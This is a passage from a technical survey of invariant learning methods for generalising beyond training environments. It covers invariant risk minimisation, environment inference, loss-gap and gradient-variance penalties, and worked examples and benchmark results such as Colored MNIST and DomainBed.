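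Small violations of invariance are also hard to detect. If q were 0.90 in one environment and 0.91 in the other, the pair would fail the label condition, but a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would need tens of thousands of reviews to detect this with 80% power. Sampling noise also makes exact invariance impossible. Kamath and colleagues take three environments in which the digit points to the wrong label 25% of the time and the colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They shift these percentages by half a point or less, as sampling might, and impose the exact constraint of invariant risk minimisation with linear classifiers. The only predictor that satisfies the constraint gives even odds for every image. A usable method therefore has to tolerate small violations, but then it also admits features like X2 that are only slightly unstable in training.

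Even if we know the right invariance set, we may not be able to tell from the training environments which member to use. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, X1 and X2 are both invariant over the whole family, but no invariant predictor uses both. The loss is always 0.47 with X1 and 0.47 + 0.09θ with X2, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, X2 has the lower training loss, although its worst-case loss over the family approaches 0.50.

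### Inputs outside the training range

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a failure in neural networks that extra environments fix only if they cover nearly the whole range of possible spurious features. They draw a ball around the typical spurious features of each training environment and construct a representation that outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them. With many spurious dimensions, almost all the training data lie inside the balls, so the predictor looks invariant and its penalty for violating invariance is exponentially small.

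If a new environment's spurious means are far from all the training means, nearly all its inputs fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the spurious relations are also reversed and strong enough, it misclassifies nearly every case. The proof shows that such a bad near-optimal solution exists, but training may not find it. No amount of data from inside the balls would reveal the problem, because the label condition does not constrain the predictor on inputs that never occur in training.

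### Inferring the environments from pooled data

So far, the learner has known which environment each example came from. Many data sets lack this information, and environments that were split for convenience may hide the relevant differences, as M1 and M2 do. Liu and colleagues designed heterogeneous risk minimisation to find the environments and the invariant features together. It takes pooled data and a chosen number of clusters, and starts by treating all features as variant.

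1. It fits one prediction rule per cluster, from the variant features to the label. Each example joins a cluster with a probability that depends on the cluster's size and on how well its rule predicts that example's label. The algorithm alternates between fitting the rules and reassigning the examples.
2. It treats the clusters as environments and learns a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Training favours masks that predict well and use few features, and a penalty on the variance of the gradients favours relations that are stable across clusters.
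3. The features that the mask suppresses become the variant features for the next round, and the method returns to step 1.

The procedure repeats because good environments help identify the variant features, which in turn help find good environments. Clustering on all the features at once blurs the differences between clusters, because the stable features predict the label equally well in every cluster.

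In the 2021 anti-causal simulation described earlier, the noise in the spurious features grows from the first training environment to the last test environment. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over ten runs. Only invariant risk minimisation received the true environment labels.

| Method | First training (1 spurious feature) | Last test (1 spurious feature) | First training (5 spurious features) | Last test (5 spurious features) |
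|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.290 | 0.689 | 0.238 | 0.980 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.306 | 0.392 | 0.287 | 0.504 |
| Heterogeneous risk minimisation, one round | 1.060 | 1.430 | 0.455 | 0.533 |
| Heterogeneous risk minimisation | 0.317 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.335 |

The full method is the only one whose error hardly rises, and it does poorly after just one round, so the repetition matters. Liu and colleagues see the method's lead over invariant risk minimisation as evidence that the environment labels supplied with a dataset can be inadequate. The mask probably helped too, because the stable and spurious features are separate columns in these data.

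Masking fails for photographs, where no column is purely stable or purely spurious. The kernel version by Liu and colleagues replaces the network with a linear approximation around its initial weights. It learns an invariant direction in that approximation's feature space, removes this direction from every example, and clusters what remains. Neither paper proves that the alternation reaches the right answer from an arbitrary starting point.

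### Why pooled data are not enough

In the noisy version of M1, ignoring the signature, shape and background each match the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Dividing the photographs by whether the background matches the label recovers A and B, and makes the background look spurious. If they are divided by whether the shape matches the label, the shape is always right in one half and always wrong in the other, while the background is right 90% of the time in both, so the shape looks spurious and the background looks invariant. The pooled data are symmetric between shape and background, so they give no reason to prefer either division.

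Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this problem is general. Their main example uses the frequencies of Colored MNIST, with X1 for the digit's shape and X2 for its colour:

- In the first process, X1 matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, and X2 matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- In the second process, X2 matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, and X1 matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

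An equal mixture of the two environments gives the same joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y in both processes. A method given only the mixture must return the same answer for both, although the invariant feature is X1 in the first and X2 in the second. Their theorem constructs such an alternative process for essentially any pooled distribution that includes spurious features.

They then built the second process as an image data set in which colour is the invariant feature. Environment inference for invariant learning, which infers environments from the errors of an ordinarily trained model, reached 67.2% test accuracy on Colored MNIST but only 17.8% on the new data. Invariant risk minimisation with the true environment labels reached 66.4% on Colored MNIST and 84.7% on the new data.

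This is consistent with the good results of heterogeneous risk minimisation, which depend on the assumption that the relation that varies most between clusters is the spurious one. The simulation is built to make this assumption true, but in other datasets the pooled data cannot confirm it.

### Adding a clue about the environment

Lin and colleagues propose using an extra variable Z, such as the time or place of collection. Their method learns a function that assigns examples to environments from Z alone, and chooses the assignment that makes the current representation look least invariant. The representation is then trained to predict well under that assignment. For selecting variables, they prove that this finds the invariant features under two main conditions:

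- Once the invariant features are known, no grouping based on Z gives further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some grouping based on Z changes its relation to the label.

The proof also assumes that adding a feature to an unstable one never makes the instability disappear. The two-feature example violates this assumption because, in e1 and e2, the pair passes the invariance test although X2 alone fails it. Even a perfect record of the environment would not help, because e1 and e2 lack the variation needed to reveal the instability.

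In a simulation where the strength of the spurious relation changed halfway through the period, the new method used the time of each example as Z. Its worst test accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for invariant risk minimisation with the true division, 57.3% for ordinary training, and 50.0% for heterogeneous risk minimisation, which was no better than guessing. On house prices, with the year of construction as Z, the new method's worst error was 0.482, compared with 0.572 for heterogeneous risk minimisation and 0.670 for ordinary training.

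Accuracy depends a good deal on the choice of Z. When models trained on other regions predicted land cover in Africa from satellite data, accuracy was 66.1% with latitude and longitude as Z and 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues explain that climate variables did worse because climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition. For detecting smiles in portraits, the worst accuracy was 47.6% with one annotated attribute as Z, the same as with ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven.

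### Recent work on environment inference

Newer methods still depend on such assumptions. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) separates each graph's stable features from its environmental ones and groups the graphs with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It then combines each stable representation with many environmental ones and trains the model to give the same prediction for every combination.

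Grouping by features alone can be misleading when those features are effects of the label. In environment e1 of the two-feature example, grouping the reviews by X2 makes P(Y = 1 | X1 = 1) equal to 0.988 in one group and 0.5 in the other. The stable feature X1 looks unstable, although all the reviews come from a single environment. Grouping by the environmental features avoids this problem if they add no information about the label once the stable features are known.

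*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) also learns the environments. It motivates its method by assuming that an invariant representation exists, but its theoretical guarantees do not use that assumption, so they do not show that the method recovers such a representation.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a check on constructed environments. It requires at least one input feature to share 0.05 nats (0.072 bits) of mutual information with the environment, on the grounds that an invariance penalty otherwise has nothing to act on. The paper's own environments pass, with 0.57 to 0.90 bits. But the check would reject e1 and e3, which expose X2 completely, because X1 and X2 each equal 1 half the time in both environments and so neither feature alone carries information about E. Conversely, a pair of environments in which P(X1 = 1) rises from 0.5 to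 0.9 while q stays at 0.9 would pass with 0.15 bits but reveal nothing about X2. The check looks only at the inputs, so it cannot measure whether the relation between features and label changes, which is what matters.

Data that arrive in groups are more promising. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns whole trajectories of a physical system to environments, without knowing how many environments there are. All the observations in one trajectory share an environment, so the learner can compare relations across trajectories. Photographs from the same camera and scans from the same patient also form groups, unlike a pooled set of single photographs.

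## Training objectives built on the definition, and their results

The constraint I(Y;E|Φ) = 0 applies to the true distributions, but a network learns from samples. A training method therefore needs a quantity that it can estimate from data and reduce by gradient descent, and that reaches zero when the constraint holds. The most direct candidate is the difference between the losses of two predictors.

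### A game between three networks

Chang and colleagues train three networks together. A generator selects the words of a review that make up Φ. A plain predictor forecasts the label from Φ, and an informed predictor forecasts it from Φ and the environment. Write L for the log loss of the plain predictor and L′ for that of the informed one. Each predictor minimises its own loss, and the generator minimises

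L + λ h(L − L′),

where λ is the weight of the penalty and h is an increasing function, such as h(t) = t. The generator's objective is low when Φ predicts the label well and the environment adds nothing.

Let K and K′ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true probabilities and the forecasts of the plain and informed predictors. Then

L − L′ = H(Y|Φ) + K − H(Y|Φ,E) − K′ = I(Y;E|Φ) + K − K′.

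The gap is therefore exact when both predictors are perfect. If the informed predictor is poorly trained, K′ is large and the gap is too small. In the two-feature example with all three environments, the pair (X1, X2) violates the constraint by 0.192 bits, but the measured gap is zero if the informed predictor has not yet learned to use E and gives the same forecasts as the plain one.

This may explain Koyama and Yamaguchi's negative result. They tried a similar objective on Colored MNIST and their extension of it, with a four-layer network for the representation and another for the predictor. Even when the gap was nearly closed, accuracy in the training environments did not carry over to others. They suspect that training did not estimate the environment-specific predictors well, because the best predictor changes whenever the representation does.

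### Film and beer reviews

The game worked better on text. Chang and colleagues divided 25,000 film reviews at random into two environments and added a comma or a full stop to the text as a false clue. The mark matched the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In the test reviews it matched only 10% or 30% of the time.

On the test reviews, a standard method that maximises mutual information without the constraint selected the added punctuation in 78% of cases and classified 72.3% of the reviews correctly. The three-network method never selected the punctuation and classified 87.1% correctly. However, both methods were tuned on validation reviews in which the added punctuation was random, so the tuning favoured models that ignored it.

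The beer reviews are a harder test because the false clues occur naturally. A reviewer who likes the smell of a beer usually likes its taste too. To create environments, Chang and colleagues predicted the rating of one aspect from the ratings of the others. The quarter of the reviews with the smallest errors became one environment, and the next quarter became the other. They compared the selected words with human annotations. The table gives results in per cent for selections of 20 words. Precision is the share of selected words that people had marked as about the right aspect.

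| Aspect | Validation accuracy, unconstrained | Validation accuracy, three networks | Precision, unconstrained | Precision, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 77.7 | 81.3 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| Smell | 78.9 | 81.9 | 34.3 | 42.7 |
| Palate | 77.1 | 80.5 | 19.8 | 44.0 |

Accuracy was a poor measure of whether a method had found the right words. Another unconstrained method had the highest accuracy for appearance, 82.6%, but a precision of only 15.6%. The advantage of the constraint also varied. For smell, with ten-word selections, the same unconstrained method had a precision of 48.9%, slightly above the three-network method's 48.2%.

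The prediction error used to form the environments depends on the rating itself, so the environment depends partly on the label. The theory requires the relevant sentence to have the same relation to the label in both environments, but forming them this way does not guarantee that.

### From the loss gap to the variance of gradients

To avoid training a separate informed predictor, Koyama and Yamaguchi borrow an idea from meta-learning, in which a model adapts to a new task by taking a gradient step from shared weights. Let θ be the weights of one network, Lₑ(θ) its loss in environment e, and gₑ the gradient of that loss. A network informed about the environment has weights θ − αgₑ, where α is a small step size. The plain network has weights θ − αḡ, where ḡ is the mean of gₑ over environments.

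To first order in α, the loss gap in environment e is

Lₑ(θ − αḡ) − Lₑ(θ − αgₑ) ≈ α(|gₑ|² − gₑ·ḡ).

Averaging over environments gives

α(mean of |gₑ|² − |ḡ|²),

which is α times the variance of the gradients across environments, summed over all the weights. Their method, inter-environment gradient alignment, therefore minimises

mean of Lₑ(θ − αḡ) + λ · (total variance of gₑ).

The variance measures how much lower each environment's loss would be after its own step than after the shared one, which makes it a one-step version of the gap in the three-network game. Koyama and Yamaguchi describe it as an approximation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' forecasts. That is not quite right, because the divergence between two models whose weights differ by an amount proportional to α is of order α².

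The method has no separate representation because Φ is only implicit in θ, so one cannot extract the invariant feature after training. Koyama and Yamaguchi list this as a limitation.

### The penalty is not zero at the invariant predictor

Koyama and Yamaguchi apply the method to the linear example from earlier sections,

Y = X1 + noise, X2 = eY + noise,

where e is a number that identifies the environment, and X1 and both noises have variance 1. The prediction is w1·X1 + w2·X2, and its squared error is

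Lₑ = (1 − w1 − w2e)² + (1 − w2e)² + w2².

The two gradients are

∂Lₑ/∂w1 = 2(w1 + w2e − 1),

∂Lₑ/∂w2 = 2(e·w1 + (2e² + 1)w2 − 2e).

The variance of the first gradient across environments is 4·w2²·Var(e), which is zero only if w2 = 0. With w2 = 0, the second gradient is 2e(w1 − 2), whose variance is zero only if w1 = 2. So the penalty is zero only at the weights (2, 0). The invariant predictor has weights (1, 0), where the penalty is 4·Var(e).

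This happens because the penalty includes the gradient for X2 even when the prediction does not use X2. At (1, 0), the error is the noise in Y. X2 contains some of that noise, so giving X2 a little weight would reduce the loss by an amount that depends on e. At (2, 0), the error is the noise minus X1. This error is uncorrelated with Y because X1 and the noise have the same variance, so it is also uncorrelated with X2 in every environment.

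2·X1 is a poor predictor, with a mean squared error of 2, the same as always predicting zero. The gradient step in the objective corrects this. The average gradient at (2, 0) is (2, 0), so the step changes the weights to (2 − 2α, 0), which gives an error of (1 − 2α)² + 1. The error is lowest at α = ½, which gives the invariant predictor (1, 0) and an error of 1.

But this correction needs a large step, whereas the derivation of the penalty assumed a small one. Without the step, the penalty can make a good predictor worse. Suppose that the environments are e = 1 and e = −1. Ordinary training on the pooled data already finds (1, 0), because the two relations between X2 and Y cancel. If we set α = 0, the objective is lowest at

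w1 = (1 + 8λ)/(1 + 4λ), w2 = 0.

At λ = 1 this gives w1 = 1.8 and an error of 1.64.

Something similar happens with log loss. Environments e1 and e3 of the two-feature example show this for a logistic model that uses natural logarithms and codes the features as 1 and −1. When the model correctly forecasts 0.9 or 0.1 from X1 alone, the gradient for the weight on X2 is −0.144 in e1 and 0.144 in e3. As the forecasts become more extreme, the gradients move closer to zero, reaching −0.08 and 0.08 at complete certainty. The penalty therefore favours overconfidence. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this, because the more probable label stays the same.

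### Masking the features

Liu and colleagues use the same variance penalty in heterogeneous risk minimisation, but first multiply the input by a mask M. The mask removes the discrepancy in the linear example, though they do not discuss that discrepancy.

With M = (1, 0), the network receives X1 and a zero in place of X2. The weight on X2 then has no effect, so its gradient is zero in every environment. The gradient for w1, the weight on X1, is 2(w1 − 1) in every environment. Neither gradient varies across environments, so the penalty is zero for every value of w1, and minimizing the ordinary loss gives w1 = 1 without a correcting step.

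The same argument applies whenever the network sees only Φ, Φ belongs to the invariance set, and the network can represent E[Y|Φ]. With squared or log loss, the gradient at the prediction E[Y|Φ] is an average of the prediction error multiplied by a function of Φ. In every environment, the error averages to zero for each value of Φ, so all the gradients are zero even if some values of Φ are more common in one environment than in another. If the network cannot represent E[Y|Φ], a change in the distribution of Φ can produce a penalty even though the label condition holds.

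Liu and colleagues use a soft mask because optimising a strict one is unstable. Each entry is a normal random variable cut off at 0 and 1, and training adjusts its mean. For linear models, they also multiply each gradient's variance by its mask entry, so a switched-off feature adds nothing to the penalty.

### The penalty used in invariant risk minimisation

IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimisation, tests one direction instead of every weight. It multiplies the whole prediction by a number w and penalises the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to w at w = 1. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* explains that fixing w at 1 loses no generality because any non-zero scale factor in the classifier can move into the representation without changing the prediction.

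In the linear example, the IRMv1 penalty and gradient alignment give opposite results. For a prediction w1·X1, the derivative used in IRMv1 is −2·w1(1 − w1) in every environment. It is zero at w1 = 1, so the invariant predictor incurs no penalty. At w1 = 2, the point that satisfies gradient alignment, the derivative is 4, so IRMv1 penalizes it.

But checking the derivative in a single direction is a weak test. Suppose the training environments are e = 1 and e = 2. The weights (−½, ½) also make the derivative zero in both. Their errors are 1.5 and 0.5, which average to 1, the same as for the invariant predictor, so neither the penalty nor the average training loss distinguishes the two solutions. But in an environment with e = −1, the weights (−½, ½) have an error of 6.5, while the invariant predictor's error remains 1. Gradient alignment would reject these weights, because its penalty is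 positive whenever w2 is not zero.

### A variational objective

Li and colleagues start from the definition itself and add a third term, which compresses the representation in order to break ties and exclude falsely invariant features. They maximise

I(Y;Φ) − λ I(Y;E|Φ) − β I(X;Φ).

None of these quantities is easy to compute for a network, so the training objective uses a trainable substitute for each. The first, I(Y;Φ), is at least H(Y) − L for any predictor with log loss L, so lowering L raises a lower bound on it. The substitute for the second is the gap L − L′ between a plain and an informed predictor, as in the three-network game.

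The compression term requires a random representation. For each input x, an encoder network outputs a mean and a covariance matrix, and Φ is a draw from the normal distribution with these parameters. The information that Φ keeps about the input is the average divergence between p(φ|x), the distribution for one input, and p(φ), the distribution over all inputs. The latter is unknown, so they substitute a fixed distribution r(φ). Since

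average KL(p(φ|x) ‖ r(φ)) = I(X;Φ) + KL(p(φ) ‖ r(φ)),

the substitute can only overstate the information. If Φ is a single number and r is the standard normal distribution, an input with mean μ and standard deviation σ costs

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the encoder ignores the input. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, it is about 5.5 bits.

Li and colleagues call the complete objective a lower bound on the quantity they want to maximise, but this is true only if the informed predictor is good enough. The first and third substitutes are bounds in the right direction, but the gap L − L′ equals I(Y;E|Φ) + K − K′, which is below the true violation I(Y;E|Φ) when K′ exceeds K.

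Compression also need not remove a falsely invariant feature. The preprint of Li and colleagues contains an example in which the environment sets a variance σ², equal to 1 or 2 in training:

Y = X1 + noise, X2 = Y + noise, X3 = Y + noise.

X1 and the noise in Y each have variance σ², the noise in X2 has variance 10, and the noise in X3 has variance σ² − ½. U = X3 + X2/√20 equals about 1.22·Y plus noise of variance σ². Y and the noise in U both scale with σ, so the best linear estimate of Y from U is the same in both environments.

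They use this example to show how invariant risk minimisation can fail, but it is also a problem for their own remedy. U and X1 are each a single number, so a preference for fewer features gives no reason to choose X1. U violates the full label condition by exactly as much as X1 does, because both features' relations to Y scale with σ in the same way, and U leaves only half as much squared error.

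The variational method did well on a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours. The colour always matched the digit in one training environment, matched it 90% of the time in the other, and was random in the test environment. Test accuracy was 11.2% for ordinary training, 58.0% for invariant risk minimisation, 71.8% for invariant risk minimisation with an entropy penalty, and 74.2% for the variational method. The variational method's accuracy varied by 4.8 points between runs, so its 2.4-point lead over the version with the entropy penalty is uncertain.

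Li and colleagues also trained without the invariance term, which gave a test result of 69.5%, and without the compression term, which gave 66.9%. The same two results, with the same margins of error, appear in their table for an unrelated experiment on photographs with coloured lines. At least one of the tables is probably wrong, so these figures are weak evidence of how much each term contributes.

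### Colored MNIST and its extension

Koyama and Yamaguchi compared gradient alignment with ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation on Colored MNIST and on their extended version with a blue channel. They measured accuracy in the worst environment, using ten random colour frequencies for the original version and nine environments for the extended one. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with accuracies from a single test environment.

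| Method | Colored MNIST | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.592 | 0.430 |
| Gradient alignment | 0.620 | 0.594 |
| Ceiling using only the digit's shape | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling for the invariant predictor | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On the original data, the two invariance methods performed similarly, and both were well below the ceiling. On the extended version, invariant risk minimisation did worse in its worst environment than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Gradient alignment did better than guessing, which suggests that its network had learned to combine the digit's shape with the blue channel, as the maximal invariant predictor does.

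Koyama and Yamaguchi set α to zero in these experiments because training it together with a large network was unstable. This turned off the correcting step from the linear example. They measured only accuracy, so the table would not show any resulting overconfidence.

The results also depended on training details. Gradient alignment levelled off only when λ reached about 10,000. The published code for invariant risk minimisation raises the penalty weight abruptly during training, and on Colored MNIST it worked only when the increase came after roughly 200 to 300 steps. Koyama and Yamaguchi removed this sensitivity with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and used that version for their comparison.

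They also ran linear classification tests with five invariant and five spurious features. On one test, with the features mixed together and three training environments, gradient alignment had zero error, ordinary training had 8% and invariant risk minimisation had 45%. On another test, all three methods had an error of 50% with three environments and errors of 3%, 6% and 8% with ten, so the number of environments made a much bigger difference there than the choice of method.

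### Noise in the penalty

With limited data, a penalty can be positive even when the constraint holds exactly. Suppose there are two environments and a binary label, and Φ takes k values. An informed predictor can fit a separate probability to each value in each environment, so it has k more parameters than a plain predictor, and these extra parameters fit noise. By the standard theory of likelihood ratios, the loss gap on n training examples averages about k/(2n) nats, or 0.72k/n bits.

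For X1, with two values and 10,000 reviews, this false gap is only 0.00014 bits. For a representation with 1,000 values it is about 0.07 bits, roughly forty times the 0.0017 bits by which X2 actually violates the condition in e1 and e2. On new examples the gap is underestimated instead, because the informed predictor has fitted noise that makes its predictions worse. A representation of photographs may never take the same value twice, so a method cannot compare environments value by value and must assume that similar pictures have similar label probabilities.

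Gradient alignment has a related problem with sampling noise. Networks usually train on small random batches, whose gradients are noisy. This noise differs between environments, so it adds to the variance that the method penalises. In the linear example with environments e = 0.8 and e = 1, the true penalty at the invariant predictor is 0.04. With batches of 100 examples from each environment, noise adds about 0.09 on average, more than twice the true value.

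Koyama and Yamaguchi therefore computed every gradient from the full training set. They could not train a good invariant predictor with smaller batches, which they say prevented them from using larger data sets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Networks that fit the training data exactly

Large networks cause the opposite problem, in which the penalty can be zero even though the constraint fails. In Colored MNIST, the best forecast from the digit's shape has a log loss of 0.811 bits, but a large enough network can memorise the training images and their wrong labels, bringing its training loss almost to zero.

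All the penalties then disappear, whether the network uses shape or colour for new images. Both predictors in the three-network game have a loss near zero, so there is no gap between their losses. Each environment's gradient is also near zero, because no small change in the weights would reduce the loss further.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves a general version for IRMv1. If the total training loss is at most δ and the derivative changes at a rate of at most L as w changes, then the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ. A low training loss therefore guarantees a low penalty, whichever features produce it. If the training environments are similar, a model can reach a low training loss using spurious features, even without memorising.

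Stopping training early is a partial remedy. Koyama and Yamaguchi trained for only 500 steps on Colored MNIST because fewer steps usually gave better results when there were few environments. Measuring the penalty on held-out examples would also expose memorised labels, but it would not make similar environments more informative.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* instead tries to simulate more varied environments. It takes weighted sums of the training environments' penalties, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative, and minimises the largest sum. In Colored MNIST, for example, eight times the first training distribution minus seven times the second gives the test environment, where colour matches the label 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1 of the time.

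This extrapolation requires a penalty that is an average over examples, so the paper squares the derivative for each example before averaging. As a result, the noise in individual labels does not average out, and in the linear example the new penalty is 4 at the invariant predictor. Among predictions of the form w1·X1, only w1 = 0 makes the penalty zero, so a heavy penalty would shrink useful predictions. The paper nevertheless reports better accuracy and calibration than earlier variants of invariant risk minimisation on four image data sets.

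### The difficulty of searching for invariant features

Even if data are unlimited and we can measure every violation exactly, finding an invariant representation may still take too long, because each additional variable doubles the number of subsets to test.

A simple case shows that a cleverer search does not always help. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the features are independent and normal with variance 1. When the label is 1, feature i has mean μᵢ in the first environment and νᵢ in the second. When the label is −1, these means are −μᵢ and −νᵢ. Let Φ be the sum of a group of features. Its relation to the label is the same in both environments exactly when the differences μᵢ − νᵢ in that group add up to zero.

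Deciding whether any such group exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If each feature can have any real weight instead of being either included or excluded, finding a suitable combination is simple linear algebra. Soft masks and neural networks also make these choices continuous, but their training problems can have many local optima, and gradient descent may stop at a poor one.

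### Comparison with ordinary training

Designers of artificial data sets such as Colored MNIST make a spurious feature strong enough to mislead ordinary training. DomainBed is a broader test, with seven image data sets that each contain several environments. A method trains on all but one of a data set's environments and is tested on the one left out. In 2022, Li and colleagues published the following accuracies, in per cent. The camera-trap images come from the study behind the cow-on-the-beach example. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of images and has no invariance penalty.

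| Method | Average of seven data sets | Camera traps | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.2 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 62.0 | 41.2 | 40.3 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 63.4 | 44.4 | 40.7 |
| Mixup | 63.8 | 48.7 | 33.4 |
| Variational method | 64.9 | 45.8 | 39.9 |

Invariant risk minimisation was slightly worse than ordinary training on average. The variational method had the highest average of the fourteen methods tested, but only 1.7 points above ordinary training. Its average had been 65.8 in the preprint, and the change between the two versions was about half as large as that lead. Mixup did best on the camera traps.

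These scores also depend on how settings such as λ are chosen. Li and colleagues chose them by holding out one training environment at a time. Under this rule, no method reached 41% accuracy on Colored MNIST, where random guessing would give about 50%. A method can have a suitable objective and still fail because one cannot tell from the available environments how heavily to weight the penalty.

The 2025 paper on distribution extrapolation states that variants of invariant risk minimisation often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training. The study it cites for this is from 2020, so it provides little evidence about today's large pretrained models.
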